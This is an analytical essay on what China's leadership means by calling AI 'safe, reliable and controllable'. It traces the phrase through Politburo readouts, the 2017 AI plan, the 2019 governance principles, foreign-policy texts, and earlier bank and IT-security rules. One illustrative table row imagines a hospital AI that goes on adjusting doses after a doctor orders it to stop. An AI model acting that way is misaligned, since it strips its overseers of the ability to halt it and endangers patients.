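# "Safe, reliable and controllable": what China's leadership means by its phrase for artificial intelligence

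## The phrase, the meeting that made it known, and its three words

On 31 October 2018 Xi Jinping, general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, told a meeting of the party's top leaders that China must 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控 (*quebao rengong zhineng anquan, kekao, kekong*). DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy, gives this in its *Translation* (2018) as "ensure that AI is secure, reliable, and controllable". In the official summary of the meeting, the clause comes at the end of a sentence about analysing and preventing the potential risks of AI and safeguarding the people's interests and national security.

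The last three words are a formula that Chinese state documents have applied to AI since 2017, and Xi used it again in April 2025 and in July 2026. Its usual English form is "safe, reliable and controllable", which may well make an English reader think of a machine that people can switch off. The Chinese allows that reading, but "controllable" could also describe an industry that no foreign supplier can shut down, a chatbot that keeps to what the state permits, or a technology whose harms regulators can limit.

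### The Politburo and its study sessions

Xi was speaking to the Politburo, the party's central policymaking body, which had 25 members at the time, according to the South China Morning Post's *Develop and control* (2018). The Politburo usually meets once a month to discuss policy proposals and review progress, according to Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026). The Center for Strategic Translation notes that the Politburo has also held study sessions since 2002, at which an expert normally lectures on one subject and the general secretary then gives a speech. Hart counted 151 sessions by mid-2021 in *The CCP’s Shifting Priorities* (2021), about eight a year, most on the same day as the monthly meeting.

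The session of 31 October 2018 fits that pattern. Gitter, Bowie and Callan (2018) reported that earlier the same day the Politburo had discussed the growing downward pressure on the economy. It then held its first study session on AI. It did not hold a second until April 2025, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*, a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University.

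The most detailed account of how a session is prepared dates from the years of Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao. Lu (2007), in *The Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo*, described a process that took about three months. The party's Policy Research Office chose the topic, and a ministry assembled a team of researchers to write the lectures. Party officials approved the final text and then attended two or three full rehearsals, where they commented even on the lecturers' volume and pace. The session was supposed to last two hours: two lectures of 40 minutes, half an hour of discussion and ten minutes for Hu to sum up.

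In 2018 the lecturer was Gao Wen, a professor at Peking University and a member of the committee that advises on China's national AI plan. The official summary has one sentence about him, which records that he explained the issue and offered opinions and suggestions but doesn't describe them. The phrase is very unlikely to have come from him, since state documents already contained it the year before.

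The leaders may not learn much at these sessions. According to Lu, party staff told Chinese reporters that the sessions help more with carrying out policy than with making it. The East Asian Institute's *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (2021) says that under Xi they are becoming "more of a venue for policy signalling or political charade". If that is right, the published wording deserves more attention than the lecture, because the purpose of the meeting is to produce that wording.

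Lower-level officials study these speeches and reuse their fixed wording. Hart points out, for instance, that guidance on blockchain issued by two government bodies in June 2021 cites Xi's speech at a session on that subject. The three words also appear in the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee's *新一代人工智能治理原则* (governance principles for AI) of June 2019. The Beijing Institute of Technology's *5月份全校师生理论学习指南* (2025), a monthly study guide for staff and students, lists the summary of the 2025 AI session as required reading and an article by Gao Wen as optional.

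### What a readout leaves out

The official summary of a closed meeting is called a readout in English. Xinhua, the state news agency, publishes it, and for both AI sessions it was the most extensive public account at the time. DigiChina's *Forum*, a 2025 discussion among specialists, calls the readout's language "carefully crafted". The readout reports what Xi "stressed" and "pointed out", and editors choose the order and length.

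Some of that editing is visible for 2018, because a Chinese Academy of Sciences website has a collection of Xi's remarks on science that includes extracts from the speech itself. In the extracts, the formula comes at the end of a passage missing from the readout. Xi calls AI a "double-edged sword", an image he returned to in July 2026, when he said the two edges had become "increasingly apparent" (Trivium China, *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks*, 2026). He warns of possible changes to employment, shocks to law and social ethics, invasions of privacy and challenges to international norms. He then cites the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that powerful AI could be the best or the worst thing to happen to humanity, which Hawking had given to a Beijing technology conference the year before (Meng, *Stephen Hawking’s question to China*, 2017). Xi urges the leadership only after this to prepare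 before the rain comes, to strengthen its strategic assessment and to ensure that AI is anquan, kekao and kekong.

In the extracts, Xi then tells the Politburo that China's research on AI safety is relatively weak and that its policy and law are lagging behind. He asks for a system of safety regulation and assessment, and for monitoring and early warning. The readout also omits all of this, although it includes the next sentence of the speech, on research into legal, ethical and social issues, almost word for word.

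These cuts change what comes before the phrase. In the readout it comes straight after "national security", so someone reading only that text could take it to be about protecting the state. In the speech it follows a warning about the fate of humanity, which makes human control over machines a more natural reading. Neither text settles which reading is right, because the extracts from the speech are a selection too. A reading guide in Sichuan University's *学习贯彻习近平新时代中国特色社会主义思想主题教育党支部学习参考资料*, study material for party branches, describes the version in Xi's book on scientific self-reliance as the "main points" (要点) of the speech. For some other study sessions, the same guide uses "the main part". A fuller text may still come out, since Xi's *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science*, another 2018 speech, first appeared in the party's theory journal about three years after he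 gave it.

### Anquan, kekao, kekong

*Anquan* (安全) covers both safety, meaning freedom from accidents, and security, meaning protection from threats. A seat belt is an *anquan dai*, food safety is *shipin anquan* and national security is *guojia anquan*. Both meanings apply to AI in health care, a field in which Xi asked for deeper use of the technology in 2018. It is a failure of *anquan* if a Chinese hospital's AI system doubles a drug dose by mistake, and also if a thief breaks in and copies the patient records.

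Technical writing in Chinese uses anquan just as broadly. A 2018 white paper by CAICT, a government think tank, applies the term AI anquan to vulnerable networks, leaked or biased training data, opaque algorithms, harmful online content, unemployment, bodily injury, and threats to the military and the political system. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) uses "security" for nearly all of them, though it is an odd word in English for unemployment. Xi's speech moves between the senses within a few lines, from weak research on AI anquan to the effects of AI on national anquan and state secrets.

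*Kekao* (可靠), "reliable", is more straightforward. It can describe a friend or a lift, and the hospital's system is *kekao* if it reads the same scan the same way every time. The word also has a political use. In a text on scientific self-reliance, summarised in the Sichuan University guide, Xi wants national development to rest on a more *anquan* and more *kekao* foundation, and his concern is dependence on other countries. In that sense, a hospital that cannot count on its next delivery of chips lacks a *kekao* foundation, however well its software performs.

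*Kekong* (可控) joins *ke*, "can", to *kong*, "control". Like the English "controllable", it doesn't specify who does the controlling. A fire chief may call a fire kekong and an accountant may call a budget kekong, and the listener infers the rest from context. The formula provides little context. The thing to be controlled is "artificial intelligence", which could mean a single program, the companies and chips behind it, or the technology as it spreads through a country. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' 2023 *全球人工智能治理倡议* (Global AI Governance Initiative) is slightly more specific. It adds a suffix similar to "-ness" and refers to the controllability of AI *technology*, but still doesn't identify the controller.

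Chinese authors use "controllable" in different senses within a single document. The CAICT white paper calls for the "secure and controllable development" of sensors, smart chips and basic algorithms to overcome a foreign "stranglehold". A few pages later, it calls for keeping the impact of new technology on industry and society within a controllable range.

Gao Wen's later work carries the same double meaning. *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* (technical responses to the safety risks of strong AI; Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which Gao co-wrote, traced the danger of human-level AI to three sources: models that nobody can interpret, algorithms and hardware that are not kekao, and autonomous (*zizhu*) consciousness that is not kekong. This is a very clear statement of the human-control sense. Yet the paper appeared under a journal heading about AI anquan and *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), "independent and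 controllable", the standard expression for technology free of problematic foreign dependence. *Zizhu* thus refers to a danger in the paper, the machine's autonomy, and to a goal in the heading, China's independence.

Xi was already using this longer, more specific expression before the AI session. On 22 October 2018, nine days earlier, he told staff at Gree, an appliance maker, that China should make its key core technologies *zizhu kekong*. He also applies the phrase to the sources of the country's crop seeds. When he discussed the risks of AI, he left *zizhu* out. That is some evidence that he had more than supply in mind, though I would not rely on it heavily, because elsewhere in the same speech he asked the Politburo to ensure that core AI technologies are firmly in China's own hands.

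### Four things "controllable" can mean

The hospital's system could stop being controllable in four quite different ways.

| Meaning | Who controls | What they control | What failure would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Doctors, engineers and other people in charge of the system | The AI system as it runs | A doctor orders the system to stop, and it goes on adjusting doses |
| Control over supply | China, through its state and its companies | The chips, software and other technology the system needs | The foreign chip supplier cuts the hospital off |
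| Control over content | The party-state | What the system may say, and whether the public may use it | A patient asks about politics and gets a forbidden answer |
| Containment of risk | Regulators | The harms of AI as its use grows | The system spreads to hundreds of hospitals faster than regulators can follow |

Success in one row does little to achieve the others. The hospital could replace every foreign chip with a Chinese one and still have a machine that doesn't stop on command. It could filter out all talk of politics without fixing the dosing errors. The one real dependence between the rows is that containment rests partly on human control, because a regulator's order to suspend the system works only if the system shuts down when hospital staff try to turn it off.

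The remedies differ as well, so the measures a text calls for can help show which sense of *kekong* it intends. A demand for domestic chips points to supply, and one for early warning points to containment. By that test, the passages around the formula in the 2018 speech are mostly about containment. The Hawking remark hints at human control, and the demand for supply appears some way from the formula. Control over content is absent from the published extracts, but Xi raised it three months later, at a Politburo study session on the media in January 2019, where he called for "mainstream values" to steer the algorithms that distribute news. The verb he used was *jiayu* (驾驭), to drive or rein in, as one does a horse.

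## Where the phrase appears, from 2017 to 2026

The State Council, China's cabinet, used the phrase in its *New Generation AI Development Plan*, published on 20 July 2017, fifteen months before Xi used it at the Politburo. Under the plan, China was to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The word *kekong* occurs three times in the plan and describes something different each time.

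### Three uses in the 2017 plan

The plan opens with an assessment of China's situation, which covers competition between countries, economic growth, the benefits for society, and then the "new challenges" that come from AI's uncertainty. The State Council named four problems: changes to the structure of employment, shocks to law and social ethics, invasions of privacy, and challenges to the norms of international relations. It concluded that China had to take precautions, reduce risk as far as possible and 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控发展. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives this as "ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI".

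Xi listed the same four problems in the same order in his 2018 speech, in a part that the readout omitted. Whoever drafted the speech very probably worked from the plan and took both the formula and the list of dangers from it. The speech added a quotation from Stephen Hawking. The plan's list weakens the human-control reading for 2017, because nothing in that paragraph concerns a machine that escapes its operators. Software can lead an employer to lay off staff even when it works exactly as instructed. The plan comes closest to describing a runaway machine many pages after the formula, where the State Council includes 机器人异化, roughly "the alienation of robots", among subjects for international research.

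In the paragraph just before the one with the formula, the State Council discussed AI as an instrument of government. It praised AI's ability to grasp changes in the thinking and psychology of groups, and called its role in maintaining social stability "irreplaceable". A few lines later, it listed social stability among the things AI may disturb. Officials who think about AI this way could easily count politically unwelcome output as one of its risks, although the plan doesn't mention such output here.

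The clause ends with *fazhan* (发展), "development", and the three adjectives describe how that development should go. Xi's 2018 version is identical except that it omits this word, so the adjectives describe AI itself. The difference may not mean much, because officials went on using both forms, and the shorter one may simply have sounded better in a speech.

The second use is in a passage on research and industry, which states that China should be ahead in theory, occupy the commanding heights in technology, and have applications that are *anquan kekong*. This use is the easiest of the three to read as being about supply, since Chinese technology policy applies the same two words to equipment that the state can trust. But the sentence already covers technological strength in a separate clause, and "applications" suggests how people use AI more than the parts that go into it.

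In the third use, the State Council wanted to regulate the development of AI "within an *anquan kekong* range". In this passage, on supervision and assessment, it told officials to watch the effects on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. Regulators were to hold designers accountable, supervise applications, and follow the whole process from the design of an algorithm to its use. They were also to punish misuse of data and breaches of privacy. The verb "regulate" and the word "range" (*fanwei*, 范围) make it fairly clear that AI has to develop within set limits. The phrase here is about containing risk, even though the same passage begins with the effects of AI on national security and state secrets.

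None of the three uses is about chips. The State Council admitted to a large gap with developed countries in core algorithms, key equipment and high-end chips, but didn't use the word *kekong* there, and *zizhu kekong* doesn't appear in the plan. *Zizhu* on its own appears throughout, nearly always referring to the autonomy of machines such as drones and driverless vehicles.

### The 2018 readout, paragraph by paragraph

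DigiChina's English version of the October 2018 readout gives Xi's remarks in four paragraphs. The first presents AI as a strategic technology, a "lead goose" that draws the rest of the flock after it, and as a way to gain the initiative in global competition. The second is about research. Xi wanted scientists to venture into the "no man's land" at the frontier, and he wanted China to fix its weaknesses and hold critical and core technologies firmly in its own hands. The third covers economic growth, from industrial upgrading to infrastructure.

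The formula comes in the fourth, which starts with daily life: schools, hospitals, housing, transport, and care for elderly and disabled people. It then covers government, with AI systems for official decision-making, smart cities, and the "deep application" of AI in public security. The next sentence is the one on potential risks, the interests of the people and national security, and it ends with the formula. Research on law and ethics follows, along with an instruction to officials to study the technology.

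A paragraph on the economy thus separates the demand for core technology from the formula, while public security is mentioned right next to it. The Chinese word *anquan* appears three times within two sentences, first in "public security" (*gonggong anquan*), then in "national security", and then as a description of AI itself. A reader who has just seen the first two uses may well think of "secure" before "safe" at the third.

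At least one specialist in party theory separated the formula from the sentence on public security in the readout's fourth paragraph. Yang Xiujun, a professor of Marxism at Shanghai University, sorted Xi's remarks on AI into four "views" in *习近平关于人工智能重要论述的形成逻辑、核心要义及实践方略* (2024), an article on the logic, content and practice of those remarks. Yang put the sentence on public security under people's livelihoods, and the formula under ethical norms, together with the call for laws and regulations. That is close to the containment sense. But Yang's ethics heading still leaves plenty of room for control over content. Later in the article, Yang argues for regulation partly on the ground that hostile forces can manipulate algorithms and that recommendation systems can spread "historical nihilism", the party's term for accounts of its past that it rejects.

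### The 2019 principles

The plan also set up an office to carry it out, and that office created the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee, which published eight principles in June 2019. The formula appears once in the announcement, as *anquan kekong kekao*, with "controllable" in the middle, and once in the preamble to the principles, as *anquan kekao kekong*, with "controllable" at the end. Both leave out the commas that usually separate the words. The order probably had no precise meaning, or someone would have corrected it.

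The fifth principle has the two-word heading *anquan kekong*, and it comes closer to an explanation than any other text in the series. It calls for AI systems to become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, until people can audit them, supervise them, trace their decisions and trust them. In a hospital, for example, staff would be able to find out why a system had doubled a dose. The systems should also resist interference. The committee was describing properties that engineers can build into a machine and an inspector can check, which fits both human control and containment of risk as meanings of the phrase. The principle does not mention foreign suppliers.

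The principle ends with a call to develop a capability for AI safety assessment and *guankong* (管控), "management and control". The State Council had set the same goal, in the same words, as one of the plan's targets for 2025.

### A fourth word for foreign audiences

In August 2023 Xi told the leaders of the BRICS countries (then Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) that they should jointly fend off risks and agree on frameworks for governing AI, to make AI technologies "more secure, reliable, controllable and equitable". This English text comes from "The World and Japan" Database (2023), an archive of diplomatic documents. The version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023) omits the new BRICS study group on AI and adds a proposal for an international mechanism with wide participation, but the quoted wording is identical.

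Two months later the sentence reappeared in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In the Chinese text, countries are to "continually raise" the safety, reliability, controllability and fairness of AI technology. The usual verb is *quebao* (确保), "ensure", which implies a guarantee, while "raise" implies only progress. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) lists the same four qualities but goes back to "ensuring" them. That makes it less likely that the 2023 text used "raise" because no regulator stands above governments to guarantee anything. China's action plan for global AI governance of July 2025 also aims to ensure that AI's development is "safe, reliable, controllable, and fair", in a translation by Sinocism (2025), a newsletter on China.

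Fairness probably entered the phrase because of the audience. China presents itself as an ally of developing countries, which worry that a few rich ones will keep the benefits of AI. In an international setting, the controller could also be a government that buys a foreign system. The initiative calls for suppliers of AI to obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and opposes the use of a technological lead to manipulate public opinion abroad. A government buying a foreign system might reasonably take "controllable" to mean that it, rather than the seller, has final authority over the system.

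### The 2025 readout and its echoes

The 2018 session covered the current state and trends of AI. The April 2025 session was about how to strengthen both the development and the regulation of AI, and its readout covers regulation at much greater length. *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, prints the Chinese and English side by side, with six paragraphs of remarks by Xi.

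The first paragraph claims a great leap in China's AI strength but admits weaknesses in basic theory and core technology. CSET's English version lacks this admission, so its next sentence, about facing "disparities", is rather hard to follow. In the second paragraph, Xi asks for a concentrated effort on high-end chips and basic software, and for a system of AI hardware and software that is *zizhu kekong*. The third paragraph covers data and industry, and the fourth covers money and education.

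The fifth paragraph is about risk. Xi says AI has brought opportunities that are 前所未有 and risks that are 前所未遇. Both translate as "unprecedented", but the first means roughly "never had before" and the second "never met before". He then asks officials to hurry with laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical standards, and to build systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, to ensure that AI is *anquan, kekao, kekong*. The sixth is about international cooperation.

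The 2025 readout omits the clause on the people's interests and national security that introduced the formula in 2018. The terms "national security" and "public security" don't appear anywhere in it. The remedies are now much more detailed, and nearly all of them are government measures to limit harm.

The specialists in DigiChina's forum disagreed about how much of this was new. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that documents at this level usually give safety a sentence or two, and that the leadership had never before called the risks of AI unprecedented. They also noted that Xi named no specific technology or danger. Helen Toner of CSET was most struck by how little the message had changed, given how much AI had changed. These observations are compatible because the formula was old but most of the paragraph around it was new. Another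 contributor, Kevin Neville, grouped "controllability" with "self-reliance" and saw both as responses to pressures such as American export controls on chips. His reading fits the second paragraph well but the fifth poorly, although the same word appears in both in English.

Xi didn't always use all three words. A few days after the session, he visited AI developers in Shanghai and asked for more high-quality products that were *anquan kekao* (safe and reliable), according to the state broadcaster CCTV. Perhaps "controllable" seemed out of place in a remark about products for customers, but a single sentence on a tour is weak evidence for that.

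Other officials soon borrowed from the readout. In November 2025 Li Mingzheng, a vice-minister of justice, spoke about "red lines" in AI law at an internet conference in Wuzhen. *Senior officials call for legal 'red lines' in AI development* (Jiang, 2025) reports that he wanted to guard against potential risks while promoting innovation, "ensuring AI develops in a safe, reliable, and controllable manner". He also spoke of grasping the trends and patterns of AI development, wording that comes almost directly from Xi's paragraph on risk. Like the 2017 version, his version of the formula is about development. Xi's speech in Shanghai in July 2026 repeats most of the 2025 sentence, but as a description of what China already does.

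### The main uses compared

The table covers the main uses up to July 2026. It leaves out the Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 and the texts of autumn 2026, so it does not show whether the phrase appears in them.

| Date | Author and text | Wording | What the words describe | Neighbouring clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council, plan, paragraph on challenges | 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控发展 (ensure the safe, reliable and controllable development of AI) | The development of AI | Take precautions; reduce risk as far as possible |
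| July 2017 | State Council, plan, passage on research and industry | 应用上安全可控 (safe and controllable in application) | Applications | Lead in theory; occupy the heights in technology |
| July 2017 | State Council, plan, passage on supervision | 规制在安全可控范围内 (regulate within a safe and controllable range) | The range within which AI develops | Watch the effects on employment and ethics |
| October 2018 | Xi, readout in DigiChina | 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控 (ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable) | AI | Prevent potential risks; safeguard the people's interests and national security |
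| June 2019 | Expert Committee, announcement | 确保人工智能安全可控可靠 (the same, with "controllable" second) | AI | Coordinate development and governance |
| June 2019 | Expert Committee, preamble to the principles | 确保人工智能安全可靠可控 (the usual order, without commas) | AI | Coordinate development and governance |
| June 2019 | Expert Committee, fifth principle | 安全可控 (safe and controllable) | AI systems | Transparency, auditing, resistance to interference |
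| August 2023 | Xi to BRICS leaders, in "The World and Japan" Database | "more secure, reliable, controllable and equitable" | AI technologies | Fend off risks; agree on frameworks and standards |
| October 2023 | Foreign ministry, Global AI Governance Initiative | 安全性、可靠性、可控性、公平性 (safety, reliability, controllability, fairness) | AI technology | Prevent risks; agree on frameworks and standards |
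| July 2024 | Shanghai Declaration, Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office | "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness" | The process of developing and applying AI | Promote development and application |
| April 2025 | Xi, readout in CSIS | 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控 (as in 2018) | AI | Laws and ethical standards; monitoring, warning and emergency response |
| July 2025 | Global action plan, in Sinocism | "safe, reliable, controllable, and fair" | The development of AI | Harness AI's potential through global cooperation |
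| November 2025 | Li Mingzheng, in Jiang | "in a safe, reliable, and controllable manner" | The development of AI | Promote innovation; guard against potential risks |
| July 2026 | Xi, speech in Shanghai | 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控 (as in 2018) | AI | Improve laws and ethical standards; let AI run both fast and steadily |

Apart from the shorter *anquan kekong*, the formula has three words in statements about what China should do at home and four in statements about what the world should do. The July 2026 speech fits this pattern because Xi, though addressing a foreign audience, used the three-word version in a paragraph on China's own policy. Fairness does appear in the domestic readout of 2025, where Xi wants AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair" direction, but in a separate phrase that omits "controllable".

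*Anquan* always comes first, even when the other two words change places. The formula also tends to counterbalance calls for growth. In 2017 China was to make AI safe, reliable and controllable "while vigorously developing" it. Li paired the formula with innovation, and in 2026 Xi used the image of a horse that runs fast without stumbling. None of these statements specifies who is supposed to control AI.

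### What the position of the phrase can prove

Chinese drafters arrange texts like these by subject, so the text around a phrase is some guide to its meaning. Here it counts most clearly against reading the formula as a demand for Chinese chips. If "controllable" chiefly meant freedom from foreign suppliers, the 2025 readout would contain the same demand twice, three paragraphs apart and in different words, with ethical standards proposed the second time as the way to meet it. A demand for domestic technology would also belong with the passages that promote growth, whereas the formula usually appears in passages about restraint.

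Core technology and the formula also appear separately in the published extracts from the 2018 speech, so Xinhua's editors did not create the separation in summarizing it, at least for that year.

The argument is still weaker for 2018 than for 2025, because in 2018 the words "national security" come directly before the formula. The State Council's 2017 plan had linked national security to winning the international competition in AI. An official with that plan in mind could count an American ban on chip exports among the "potential risks" that Xi wanted to prevent. The placement makes this reading less natural but does not rule it out.

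It helps much less with the other three meanings, because a paragraph about risk could cover a machine that ignores its operators, a chatbot that repeats forbidden opinions and a wave of layoffs. The remedies in the 2025 paragraph fit containment best, but laws and rules for applications can also control content, and an emergency response may depend on someone being able to switch a system off.

The table's fourteen rows also provide far fewer than fourteen independent pieces of evidence. The 2018 speech reuses the plan's list of problems, and the committee behind the 2019 principles was set up because of the plan. The initiative of October 2023 repeats Xi's sentence from August. Li and the July 2026 speech both draw on the readout of April 2025. Most of the table therefore comes from three texts, written in 2017, 2023 and 2025. An official who copies a sentence keeps the phrase in the same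 position whether or not he has thought about what it means.

In July 2026, Xi asked all countries to ensure that AI always remains "under human control". This said who should control AI, but it came in a different passage from the one containing the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable".

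## Control over the supply of technology

The phrase *anquan kekong* was already in use in Chinese policy, mostly in rules about computer equipment, when the State Council included it in its AI plan in July 2017. Those rules were usually meant to guard against the companies that sold the equipment, which were often American. If "controllable" kept this meaning when officials began to apply it to AI, the phrase is largely about who supplies China's chips and software.

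### The bank rules of 2014

In September 2014 the China Banking Regulatory Commission and three other government bodies told banks to adopt information technology that was *anquan kekong*. According to KPMG's *Cyber Security and the Impact on Banks in China* (2015), each bank had to raise the share of such technology by at least 15% a year from 2015 (evidently percentage points, since five such increases make 75), until it reached 75% in 2019. Banks also had to spend at least 5% of their annual IT budgets on research into it.

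*試析中國銀行業資訊技術規範可能引發的貿易問題* (Chen, 2015), an analysis of the rules in a Taiwanese trade-law newsletter, quotes the regulators' definition of secure and controllable technology. It is technology that meets the information security needs of banking and whose technology, outsourcing and supply chain risks are *kekong* ("controllable"). The definition is a little circular because it uses the word it is meant to explain, but it does specify which risks have to be controllable.

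Technology risk, as KPMG explains it, comes from using the equipment at all. Outsourcing risk is the chance that a bank loses know-how, leaks information or has to interrupt its business because outsiders run its systems. Supply chain risk is the chance that it can't get maintenance, support or upgrades because deliveries stop or someone else's intellectual property rights prevent it. None of these risks depends on the supplier's nationality, since a bank in Chengdu can also lose its technical support when a company in Shenzhen goes bankrupt.

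Nationality came in with the details. In December 2014 the regulators issued guidelines with an appendix that divided IT products into ten categories and more than 60 subcategories, each with its own test. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons picked out the most notable requirements:

- Vendors generally had to set up research and service centres in China.
- They had to file the source code of certain products with the banking regulator.
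- For some products, Chinese citizens or institutions had to own or control the intellectual property.
- The risk in the supply chain had to be controllable, which the firm thought might mean using more local vendors.

For firewalls the required share was 100%, Chen notes, and the intellectual property had to be *zizhu*, the "independent" of *zizhu kekong*.

This was not quite a ban on foreign technology. Under the appendix, a Chinese company could pass the *zizhu* test without exclusive ownership if it held long-term rights to the technology and could build on it without restriction. KPMG suggested that foreign firms might comply through joint ventures or joint research with Chinese ones. But a buyer with a deadline would have found it much simpler to choose Chinese products.

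In less than four months, regulators had turned a definition about three kinds of risk into purchasing tests that favoured domestic products. King & Wood Mallesons saw a preference for domestic vendors in the rules, "though not in an express manner". This is probably the clearest example of how regulators can come to use "controllable" to mean "Chinese", even when that isn't part of the official definition.

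### The foreign objections and the suspension

The United States took the matter to the World Trade Organization in March 2015, where it asked, "Could China explain what 'controllable' means?" Reuters' *US questions China at WTO on banking technology restrictions* (2015) reports that American officials also asked what made software "indigenous", and whether Chinese nationals had to write most of the code, whether they had to write it on Chinese territory, or whether a Chinese copyright was enough. They also asked whether China had excluded the possibility that a foreign product might be more secure.

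The European Union and Japan shared these concerns. BusinessEurope (2015), a federation of European employers, argued that the rules would hurt European suppliers, European banks in China, and the integration of Chinese banks into the global market. According to Chen, China replied at the WTO that rapid technological change had created new challenges for banks, and that its measures followed international practice and contributed to global financial stability.

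China had grounds for suspicion. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, had disclosed that American spy agencies planted code in technology exports. A bank worried about hidden code could distrust its supplier for reasons unrelated to industrial policy. The demand for source code addressed this worry fairly directly. The demand for Chinese intellectual property did much less, because a program can have a back door even if a Chinese company owns the patent. That demand makes more sense as help for Chinese industry, and Chen points out that the regulators listed the promotion of strategic emerging industries among their aims.

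Regulators suspended the December guidelines in a notice dated 13 April 2015. Three days later Zhao Zeliang, an official at the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, explained the decision to foreign trade associations. One of them, USITO, reported in *CBRC "Secure & Controllable" Guidelines Officially Suspended* that he said parts of the guidelines conflicted with China's own principles and had to be revised, but that the government would still require the banking regulator to improve IT security. ITWeb reported that one banker found the government's concern reasonable but thought complying with the rules was technically impossible.

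In Zhao's remark, a central regulator was in effect saying that the banking officials had gone too far in applying the term. A government might also say this to get out of a trade dispute, and the American commerce secretary was on a trade mission to China that week. The banking regulator conceded less, telling the Financial Times that promoting information security in the industry was "completely necessary", according to Pinsent Masons, another law firm. Before the end of the year, banking officials were asking Western technology companies for their opinions on a new version, according to Pinsent Masons' *China re-starts banking technology discussions*.

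By then the term had spread beyond banks. The US Trade Representative's *2016 China Report to Congress* describes a State Council plan of September 2015 that set a timetable for critical departments to adopt "secure and controllable" products by 2020. It also describes similar policies for insurance and e-commerce. American officials saw in these policies "an apparent long-term goal of replacing foreign ICT products and services". Chinese officials denied this and, at trade talks in November 2016, affirmed that the policies were not to limit foreign sales unnecessarily or impose unnecessary conditions based on nationality.

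The word "unnecessarily" gave them wide discretion. Still, eight months before the AI plan, China's stated position was that a foreign product could be secure and controllable.

### A separate term for independence

By this time, Chinese lawmakers had used a different term for technology that China makes for itself. Article 24 of the National Security Law, which they passed on 1 July 2015, commits the state to speeding up the development of *zizhu kekong* strategic high technologies and core technologies in important fields. Article 25 commits it to making core network technologies, critical infrastructure, and the information systems and data of important fields *anquan kekong*. DigiChina's *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015) preserves the distinction reasonably well, with "indigenous, controllable" in Article 24 and "security and controllability" in Article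 25.

Article 24 also uses its term for technologies that China has yet to develop, while Article 25 mostly applies its term to systems that China already runs. A hospital's patient records can be *anquan kekong*, but it would be odd to call them independent of foreign suppliers. Article 25 also covers hacking, the theft of secrets and the spread of "unlawful or harmful information", so lawmakers were concerned with more than the supply of equipment.

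*Zizhu* means roughly "acting on one's own". The term *zizhu kekong* usually appears with "key core technologies". According to the glossary in the Center for Strategic Translation's *Safeguard Technological Security* (2025), Party leaders use this expression mainly for technologies that Chinese firms can't make, or can make only with foreign parts or expertise. They use it to urge officials, scientists and industrialists to build the capacity to make these technologies with Chinese resources alone. Saying that such a technology should be *zizhu kekong* means that China should be able to keep producing it if every foreign supplier stopped supplying it.

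*Anquan kekong* is about whether users can trust and manage their technology. If a Chinese bank licensed an American database, inspected the code and learned to maintain it without outside help, the database might well be *anquan kekong*, but few officials would call it *zizhu kekong*. A database that Chinese programmers wrote from scratch and filled with security holes would be independent of foreigners but not *anquan*.

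Xi drew much the same distinction on 19 April 2016, in a speech on cybersecurity and the digital economy. Doshi, de La Bruyère and colleagues (2021), in *China as a "Cyber Great Power"*, translate the relevant passage. China does not reject any new technology that raises productivity and improves people's lives, Xi said, but it has to work out which technologies belong in which of four groups:

1. those that China can bring in from abroad, but which must be *anquan kekong*
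2. those that it can bring in, absorb and then improve
3. those that it can develop together with others
4. those that it must develop by itself.

Xi uses *anquan kekong* here as a condition on imports, so he can't have meant "free of foreign technology" by it. He put technology that China had to develop alone in a separate group and used a different expression for it.

In the same speech, Xi called dependence on others for core technology China's "biggest hidden danger". He compared an internet company that relies on foreign countries for its core components, however large, to a house built on someone else's foundation. The distinction between the two terms therefore shows only that Xi used other words for supply, not that he cared little about it.

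Six months later, at a Politburo study session on 9 October 2016, he used the two terms together. In one sentence of the readout, he asked officials to speed up the plan for replacing foreign products with domestic ones that were *zizhu kekong*, and to build an information technology system that was *anquan kekong*. The natural reading is that domestic replacement is a means of building the secure and controllable system. If so, the terms still differ in meaning, but an official could reasonably conclude that the surest way to make something *anquan kekong* was to buy it from a Chinese company.

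The Cybersecurity Law of November 2016 directs governments to promote network products and services that are *anquan kexin* (安全可信), "secure and trustworthy". This wording avoids *anquan kekong*, the term that had caused so much trouble with trading partners, although the US Trade Representative still counted the law among China's "far-reaching and onerous trade restrictions". Xi was still using *anquan kekong* in 2019, when he asked officials to give it and open innovation equal weight, according to the title of an instruction in a Sichuan University collection of his remarks. That is consistent with the remarks of April 2016, in which technology could come in from abroad as long as China could control it.

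### The national standard of 2018

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Controllability Evaluation Index for Security of Information Technology Products* (2018) gives a much fuller official account of the term. This national standard, GB/T 36630, appeared on 17 September 2018, six weeks before Xi's first speech to the Politburo on AI. The T means that it is a recommended standard, which companies don't have to follow unless a regulator or a customer insists. One part contains general principles, and others cover particular products, such as office software and general-purpose computers.

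The bank regulators had defined *anquan kekong* in terms of risks. The standard defined the aims of *anquan kekong* in terms of three user rights, each of which limits what a supplier may do.

The user's right over data means the supplier does not obtain the user's data in any form without authorisation. If the maker of the hospital's AI system quietly copies patient scans to its own servers, it violates this right.

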